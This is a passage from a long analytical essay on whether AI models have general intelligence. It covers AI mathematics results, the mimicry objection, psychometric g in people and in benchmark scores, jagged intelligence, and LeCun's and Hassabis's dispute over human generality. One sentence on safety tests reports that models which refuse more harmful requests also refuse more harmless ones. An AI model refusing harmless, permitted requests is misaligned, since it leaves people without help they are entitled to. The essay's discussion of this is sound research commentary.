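- **Mathematics.** They played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on the grounds that the models had mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. Nautilus' *Looking for signs of intelligence in chatbots* reports that when an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem, the AI supplied the main logical breakthrough. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which nobody would call obscure.
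- **Long tasks.** They wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the Navier–Stokes effort lasted 88 hours. It used thousands of AI agents in parallel, so it shows what a large system can do more clearly than what one model can.
- **Unfamiliar tasks.** They saw no evidence of reliable performance on new kinds of problem. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is such evidence, at least for small games.

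Other claims have held up better. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and a colleague had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, so the proof doesn't settle how original the models are. Both sides also agree that models still depend on people to give them goals. Nautilus describes a new test on which some newer models did worse than older ones, so progress on familiar benchmarks may still overstate how much models have improved.

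The economic evidence is harder to use. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 of how much work AI could do, which are too old to be evidence about current models. They also cite a forecast that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years, which it is too early to check. Low returns could in any case have causes other than a lack of ability. A firm would gain little from hiring a brilliant accountant if it never gave her the accounts.

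### Feser's charge of mimicry

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues assume what they need to prove. They define general intelligence by cognitive tasks, but if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular. Feser also thinks it is too broad. If gold is defined as a yellow metal, a miner with a sack of pyrite can "prove" that he has found gold. In the same way, a definition that lists tasks can't distinguish a system that is intelligent from one that imitates intelligence. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language normally results from this capacity, but isn't the same thing.

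Feser is right that the definition can't persuade anyone who believes that chess programs only mimic intelligence. Chen and colleagues would have to rely on their claim about the best explanation, which he also rejects. He compares AI to stage magic. However good a conjuror gets, we know the performance isn't real magic because we know what kind of methods conjurors use. Computers, he argues, respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so more data and better programs just make the imitation more convincing. Vannacci (2026) argues similarly in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, that we already know how language models generate text, and that this mechanism explains what they do without supposing that they understand.

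Whether an imitation is the real thing depends on what it imitates. A silk rose isn't a rose, but a mechanical pump that imitates a heart does pump blood. Feser needs to show that intelligence is more like the rose, and the fact that computers are designed to imitate doesn't show that. Nor does knowing how a model generates text at one level rule out reasoning at another. Neurons work by passing electrical and chemical signals, and nobody concludes from this that people don't reason. Knowledge of the models is also incomplete. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, told Johnson that researchers built these systems without understanding why they succeeded.

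In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro asks people who call AI "mere mimicry" to name in advance a result that would change their minds. The result must come from a test that someone could run, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. He accepts that many specific doubts about AI meet these conditions. He also cites evidence from inside language models, including representations of the world and circuits that carry out algorithms. Block should welcome this kind of evidence because it concerns how the models produce their answers.

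Feser would probably refuse the challenge because he regards his point as conceptual. That position is consistent, but it makes his point a weak defense of the human advantage. If no performance could count as evidence of intelligence, a machine's lack of intelligence doesn't predict that it will fail at any particular task. By Feser's standard, a machine could take over every job in an office while only imitating intelligence.

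*Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, suggests that the question is flawed. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That fits the evidence better than a simple yes, but it doesn't settle which abilities matter for a given purpose.

### Mathematicians who grant the results

People can also accept everything a machine has achieved and still think something important is missing. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agree that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

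Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for having new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and that the ideas in the proofs will go to waste. OpenAI's 166-page proof had little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25, said that climbing Everest is very different from arriving at the summit by air.

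The medallists are worried about whether people will understand mathematics, and they are not claiming that machines don't. A machine might understand its proof perfectly even if nobody else can follow it, or it might understand nothing and still produce a proof from which people learn a great deal.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that the proof classifying the finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. He thinks it would be a discovery in itself if famous problems turned out to need only enough computing. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal, but says universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.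 He finds it odd to blame machines for being good at what the profession chose to reward.

Tim Gowers (2026) begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* with a story that helps explain what the medallists value. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. For fourth powers, the differences eventually settle at 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. He made no progress on the theorem but learned a lot. Judged by results, the attempt was worth nothing, and if a machine had given him the proof, he would have had no need to find the pattern.

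## Whether one general ability underlies performance in people and AI models

Chen and colleagues took language models' success at many kinds of task as evidence of general intelligence. That success could come from one ability that helps with everything or from many separate abilities. Psychologists have argued over the same question about people since 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman concluded from school results that there is a single general ability.

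### How Spearman inferred a general factor

Spearman calculated the correlations between pupils' results in different subjects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of results rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means pupils who do well in one subject tend to do badly in the other. The table shows four subjects at one of the schools he studied.

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
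|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All six correlations are positive, so pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. To explain this, Spearman proposed that every subject draws on the same general ability, some more than others. A subject's loading is its correlation with that ability. If the subjects have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and mathematics, the product is 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, and the actual correlation is 0.70. For French and music, both figures are 0.57. The four loadings come close to reproducing all six correlations.

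Psychologists call this common factor g. Modern tests show the same pattern, though less strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between mental tests is 0.45 to 0.50 and that g accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

That percentage describes differences between people. It doesn't mean that half of anybody's intelligence is general, and it doesn't measure how many things one person can do. If we tested fifty versions of a chess program on openings, middlegames and endgames, the better versions would probably be better at all three, so we would find a large general factor in programs that can only play chess. In a village where everyone could do every job equally well, each person would have great breadth, but we would find no g because the villagers wouldn't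 differ. Researchers have also reported a general factor in dogs and deer, according to Ilić and Gignac, but even the highest-scoring dog can't read. By contrast, the generality score that Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed in 2021 can be calculated for a single agent.

### Rival explanations of g

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, and people in whom those 250 work well will do better on both tests. If every process counts equally, the correlation between the tests is 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5, which is about what psychologists find.

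Thomson's account also passes Spearman's check. If one test uses 81 per cent of the processes and another uses 49 per cent, their correlation will be about 0.63, or 0.9 × 0.7. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 on a general ability would have the same correlation. We can't determine from the correlations alone which account is correct.

A more recent explanation, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. A child who reads a lot learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose that starting talents for reading and arithmetic are unrelated, but each child's final level in one equals the starting talent for it plus half the starting talent for the other. The final levels will have a correlation of 0.8. An adult who is good at both may therefore have separate abilities that strengthened each other, with no single underlying ability.

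Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. Thomson's followers accept the pattern but deny that such a capacity exists. Its defenders point out that g predicts education, health and performance at work, and that versions of g from two different collections of tests correlate above 0.95. But Thomson's account also predicts these findings. Two large collections of tests would each use nearly all of the thousand processes, so their totals would nearly agree. A demanding job would use many of the same processes.

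### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public website, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure.

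Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Many scores were missing, so his main calculation uses 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a larger sample. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) does too, with scores from July 2026, but some of its 96 entries are the same model at different settings. The last row of the table comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analyses safety tests.

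| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 (safety) | 47% |

The studies use somewhat different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for which ones to keep. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three factors in 29 models, and that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60. A single dominant factor is still the usual result on tests of ability.

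Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, used a more varied set of benchmarks, including office tasks, video questions and a factory-building game. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Models score higher on a second component, which is barely distinguishable from chance, if they are good at working through tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

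### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven released over the next six months. He thinks developers were all making the same kind of model bigger in the first period and had begun to specialise by the second.

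Seven models is a very small sample, and the fall may also have another cause. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and as models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance has more influence on the correlations. Krakauer also reports a fall to 64 per cent on four benchmarks after September 2024, but that figure is based on four models, and he accepts that it can't establish a second factor. Zhu's later sample still has one dominant factor, but it mixes models of different ages, so it can't show whether models released at the same time have become less alike.

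Krakauer also sees trade-offs beneath the general factor, with models gaining in one area at the expense of another. His evidence is that once he subtracts the general factor, the leftover scores tend to be negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. Most of this is arithmetic, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the factor. Each model's five leftovers must therefore add up to about zero, so high leftovers must be offset by low ones. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs are positively correlated, however, and the leftovers for competition mathematics and advanced science had a correlation of 0.59.

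### What could produce a general factor in AI

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes the two will show positive correlations even between unrelated skills. Spearman had the same problem with age. In one group he tested, children with sharper senses seemed less intelligent, but the relationship reversed when he allowed for age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar adjustment and also found a fall, but the margin of error included no fall. Neither result suggests that release dates alone explain the factor. The adjustment probably removes too much, since some of the improvement from year to year may be in general ability.

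Size has a similar effect. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), by Ryan Kearns, reports that the largest factor in the study of 29 models correlated at 0.70 with size, measured on a logarithmic scale. When Kearns allowed for size in a different set of models, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu. These results are compatible with a general ability, because greater size may give a model one. Ilić and Gignac compare size to the density of neurons in a brain. But a bigger model also has room for more separate skills, which could produce the same correlations without a general ability.

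Training data could work much as Thomson described. Web text mixes subjects, so a developer who collects twice as much gets more law, more chemistry and more computer code. Models trained on more text would then do better in all three, even if what they learned about law didn't help them with chemistry.

Some samples also count nearly identical models many times. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 publicly available models, many of which people had made by modifying or merging a few originals. Treating them all as independent makes any pattern look more certain than it is. Hardy and colleagues used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures. The best overall had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, so even in this sample the general factor did not fully account for the models' answers.

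The choice of benchmarks matters most. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. The types are mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed group, which together cover a small part of what people do. By contrast, three factors fitted the safety tests best, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused harmful requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a test that penalizes needless refusals correlated negatively with the others. These tests measure how a model behaves more than what it can do, but they show that comparing many models doesn't automatically produce a general factor.

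Epoch AI describes two worlds that could each produce the observed scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it at once because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

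In the deep world, a model that improves at mathematics and programming should also improve at jobs that nobody trained it for, whereas in the contingent world, people keep their lead in each job until somebody pays to train a model for it. A benchmark for an unusual skill that models had never been trained on would help to decide between the two, but outsiders don't know what the models have been trained on.

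### Jagged intelligence

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but not in an AI system. Her main example is a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. Subtracting the five small ones gives the wrong answer, 185. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like the kiwis' size to problems from a widely used mathematics benchmark, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

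Mitchell gives other reasons why a high score can mislead. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems or their solutions. A program that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. Exams for people are also designed for candidates who haven't memorised a large part of the internet.

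These examples are from 2025 or earlier. Mitchell thinks that failures of this kind have persisted as models improved, but the Apple results can't show whether the models of late 2026 still get the problem about small kiwis wrong. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast in 2026 that it would be rash to assume any particular weakness from 2025 remains.

Her claim about prediction seems to conflict with the factor studies. Zhu tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks modelled on paid work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, so in that sense one skill predicts another very well. Using three factors raised the figure only to 81 per cent, and with some other prediction methods the three factors did worse than the average.

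But Zhu and Mitchell are predicting different things. A model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at programming too, but a model that solves one problem may still fail a second that looks just as easy to us. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so two models can have the same score while failing on different questions.

Factor analysis also cannot detect a weakness that all the models share. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 per cent on picture puzzles and 70, 80 and 90 per cent on a law exam. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for every difference between the models. If a typical adult would score 95 per cent on the puzzles and 40 per cent on the exam, all three models are still very jagged by human standards. Models can therefore be jagged even when a few factors explain the differences between them. *ADELE technical blog*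 argues that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three underlying capabilities and also call them jagged, but those factors describe how the models differ from each other, not how they differ from people.

### Strange intelligence

Mitchell treats jaggedness mainly as a reason for caution about what AI can do. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think we should expect it from a mind built so differently from ours (*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by success across many goals and environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and admit that these labels reflect a human point of view.

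They argue against ranking all intelligent beings on one scale because there are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a uniquely correct way to divide these into types or decide how much each type should count. Two about equally plausible schemes may give the same system very different scores. Using people as the standard still involves this choice, but makes it harder to see. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same difficulty, since changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking.

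The argument still allows some comparisons. On the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in every domain, so it comes out ahead however we weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The choice of weights matters when each side is better at something, as with people and language models.

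They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but language models' scores on the usual benchmarks are strongly correlated. Most reasonable weightings will therefore put the models in roughly the same order, and a single score is a fair summary of which is ahead. The order may still change if we care about one subject, which is why Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate scores for mathematics and software. A single score also may not show how far ahead a model is. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100, and Epoch AI's general index has the same limitation.

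None of this helps us rank models against people on a single scale, because a factor found among language models summarises how those models differ from one another, and human g does the same for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument holds for that comparison.

A high IQ score is evidence that a person will do well at other things, because those abilities go together in people. We can't assume that they go together in the same way in a machine, so a machine's high score on one test proves little about its other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on some IQ tests, and that nobody should conclude from this that the models have general human-level intelligence.

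By the same reasoning, one bizarre failure doesn't refute general intelligence. Critics often cite image programs that mistake one object for another after someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study which found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody takes as proof that people aren't intelligent.

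Some failures matter more than others, though. Optical illusions affect few of the things we do, but almost every practical problem requires ignoring irrelevant information. A model that regularly failed to do this would have much less breadth than its other scores suggested. One wrong answer about kiwis wouldn't establish that, but a large drop in accuracy across hundreds of such problems would be good evidence of it.

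Chilson and Schwitzgebel add a caution about moral standing, which is whether something matters morally for its own sake. If intelligence itself gives a being moral standing, a system that thinks very differently from us might have that standing, and we could easily fail to notice. But intelligence may matter only because it tends to occur with something else, such as sentience, the capacity to feel. In that case, a machine's intelligence is a poor guide to its moral standing, because the two traits might not occur together in a mind so unlike the ones we know.

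## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputes the usual assumption in comparisons between people and machines that human intelligence is general. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He said that people are under an illusion when they see their own intelligence as general.

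LeCun's main example was chess. A player can choose a move by working through the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on. People are too slow to get far this way and can't hold enough positions in memory. Computers can look further ahead, so they play much better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets, but he calls brains "extremely general" because in principle they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He acknowledged that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, falls short of perfect play, but found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along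 with science and the Boeing 747.

People designed chess for people, and it would never have caught on if our brains couldn't handle it, so it is weak evidence of how we cope with problems that nobody chose to suit us. The 747 is much better evidence, because aerodynamics is the same whether or not people find it easy.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out his case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reject two common reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as making plans, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They call both reasons circular because each defines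 "general" by what people can do, which makes people general by definition.

That argument works only against someone who chooses the range of tasks by looking at people. Someone else could start from a different list, such as every task that any animal or machine can do, and find that people can learn more of those tasks than any other animal can.

Goldfeder and colleagues then ask whether Carlsen is "actually any good at chess". He isn't compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good by human standards but not objectively, and that we overrate him because we are human too.

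But judging people against computers is also a comparison. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, so today's engines may look poor beside some future one, and by the same reasoning today's engines would never have been objectively good either. The example does show that people's limit at chess is far below what is possible, but the dispute is about the breadth of human intelligence, not its strength at a particular task.

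Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that a task should count towards breadth only if someone can learn to do it well. This is reasonable, but whether human intelligence is general then depends on the level of skill required. People can learn an enormous number of tasks to the level of a competent amateur. If they must match the best existing machine, they fail at chess, route planning and solving equations. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that LeCun mentioned the last two when he repeated his claim at a summit in India.

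Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is hard to make a machine walk, which people find easy, but much easier to program one to play chess, which people find hard. They argue that evolution shaped people for survival, and that walking feels easy because people have elaborate equipment for it. This is good evidence that people have specialised abilities, but they may also have a general one, since they can learn calculus, slowly and with effort, even though nothing in the brain evolved for it.

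Some psychologists think people have only specialised abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner, who holds that people are ready for certain intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. But his claim is about how the mind works, and a mind made entirely of specialised parts might still learn a great many things.

### Counting the possible rules

LeCun also has a more mathematical argument. Suppose a doorman decides whom to admit by asking two yes-or-no questions, whether the visitor is a member and whether the visitor is wearing a tie. There are four kinds of visitor, and a rule must admit or refuse each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. One admits only members with ties. Another admits members without ties and non-members with them.

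Mathematicians call this kind of rule a Boolean function. With n questions, there are 2ⁿ kinds of visitor and 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, a number that grows extremely fast.

| Questions | Kinds of visitor | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, reproduced in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun applied this to sight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting the eye's signals into two classes. The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules, which is why LeCun called people "ridiculously specialized".

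The count is correct, and the argument would work with far fewer than a million inputs. Even if it took 10¹⁶ bits, over a thousand terabytes, to describe everything that makes one brain differ from another, there could be at most 2^(10¹⁶) different brains, each with its own rule. A doorman who asks 54 yes-or-no questions can meet about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ kinds of visitor, so there are about 2^(1.8 × 10¹⁶) possible rules, far more than the number of possible brains.

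But the same calculation applies to any finite system. A computer made from the whole observable universe, storing one bit on each of its roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, couldn't represent some rules with 266 inputs, so by this standard it would also be extremely specialised. The argument rules out universal intelligence, which Hassabis never claimed for people. It can't show that people are narrower than some other system, or even that they are broader than a chess engine.

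Nearly all the rules it counts are also useless. A typical rule for 54 questions has no pattern, so the only way to state it is to list the answer for each of the 1.8 × 10¹⁶ kinds of visitor. It seems odd to call people specialised because they can't learn such a rule.

LeCun's answer to this is that we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, so the tasks we think of are the ones we can manage. He told Fridman that this is like the way physicists describe a gas by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and call the energy in the rest of its motion heat. The molecules' motion may have strong structure that we are not wired to perceive. Such structure would matter much more than the patternless rules do, but counting can't establish that it exists. Somebody would have to find a task with a pattern that some machine can learn and people can't.

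### What a brain could compute with enough time

Hassabis bases his case on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions. Turing machines can do any calculation that a computer can do. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time could follow the same instructions, and so could carry out any computation, including those of a chess engine.

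If a chess engine examines 100 million positions a second and a person needs a minute for each, the person would need about 190 years without sleep to do one second of the engine's work. Goldfeder and colleagues base their reply on this kind of limit. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because an ability that nobody could use within a lifetime counts for little, and people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

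Universality doesn't make a system broad either, since even the computer that runs a chess engine is universal. Following instructions is different from working out which instructions to follow. A clerk who carried out the engine's program on paper would beat Carlsen without learning anything about chess.

Hassabis claims more than this, because he speaks of *learning* anything computable. Strictly speaking, no computer program can do that. For any program that tries to predict the next digit in a sequence of ones and zeros, there is a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program will get every digit wrong, however much of the sequence it is given. Hassabis can rightly answer that he was describing the architecture, which could run some other program that predicts the sequence correctly.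 But something still has to find that program, and universality doesn't guarantee that a brain would.

Hassabis said that brains and AI foundation models (general-purpose models) are both approximate Turing machines. Any generality this implies for people also applies to the models, so even if his argument succeeds, it does not support the view that breadth sets people apart from machines.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

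LeCun's side and Hassabis both appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem. In the relevant version, which is about learning from examples, all learners are equally accurate on cases they haven't seen when accuracy is averaged over every possible problem.

A small example shows why. A walker knows whether red berries are safe but has to guess about white ones. Each color can be safe or unsafe, so there are four possible worlds.

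| Red berries (known) | White berries (unknown) | Guess: same as red | Guess: opposite of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Every way of guessing whether the white berries are safe, including always guessing "safe", is right in two of the four worlds. Knowing whether the red berries are safe doesn't help, because it always leaves two possible worlds, one where the white berries are safe and one where they are poisonous.

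*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. A rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and these rules are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them calculates x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and takes the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9.

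Past success with simple guesses doesn't justify the guess of 0 either, because whether a method that worked on past problems will work on the next one is itself a question about an unseen case, so the theorem's counting applies to it too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures that are each born with a fixed rule for the 19 numbers. Every day the creatures face one number, and only those whose rule gives back the same number survive. After three days of facing 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have rules that get those numbers right. If the first generation had every possible rule in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if simple rules were more common from the start, as they might be in real organisms, since simple machinery arises more easily.

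Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They add that a system which divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but learning one skill can help with many tasks. Learning to read, for example, helps a child learn law, cooking and chemistry.

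The theorem is also a poor argument for specialized methods. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a general-purpose method that does moderately well on every kind of problem, and notes that it has the same average performance as every other method. Specialized methods lose on some problems whatever they gain on others. Which method is better in practice depends on which problems come up.

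The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible problems with equal weight, and almost all of them have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain this with strings of ones and zeros. If we pick a string at random, the chance that it can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string is at most 1 in 512. In a world made of such strings, there would be nothing to learn. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky would be just as likely tomorrow as a blue one.

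Goldblum and colleagues found evidence that very different subjects share some regularities. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into the shape of a picture, and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The design relies on neighbouring points being related, which isn't true of columns in a table, but the networks still learned to predict new cases better than chance. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that a language model trained only to continue text can forecast series of measurements about as well as models built for the purpose.

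So a single learner can do well at many real problems if it prefers simple patterns. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out only a learner that does well without assuming anything. David Wolpert, who proved the theorem, similarly shows in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a method's accuracy depends on how closely its assumptions match the real world.

It is less clear why real problems have so much in common. One explanation is that the world is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers another, that people create some of the simplicity when they decide what to measure, how to classify it and what to put in a dataset. If so, a method that succeeds on all our datasets has shown breadth only over the problems that people pick, which is close to what LeCun says about people themselves.

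### Generality as a matter of degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that generality comes in degrees. Nothing can do everything, so a definition that required this would be useless for comparing a person with a chess engine. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. Neither could survive in the other's place, but people have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution can't have prepared us specifically for building aircraft and submarines.

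Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people are not universal, and that we can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs. They also treat generality in machines as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas a variant of the method behind AlphaGo set new records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. AlphaGo itself played only Go, so the added generality is in the learning method rather than the program it produced. This fits their advice to judge generality by how much something learns, not by how much it knows. They illustrate the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the way to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been.

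They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and the falcon and whale examples don't quite isolate what they want to explain. No one person invented a jet or a submarine from nothing. Thousands of people developed them over centuries, with the help of writing, so the examples are clearer evidence of what humanity can do than of what one brain can do.

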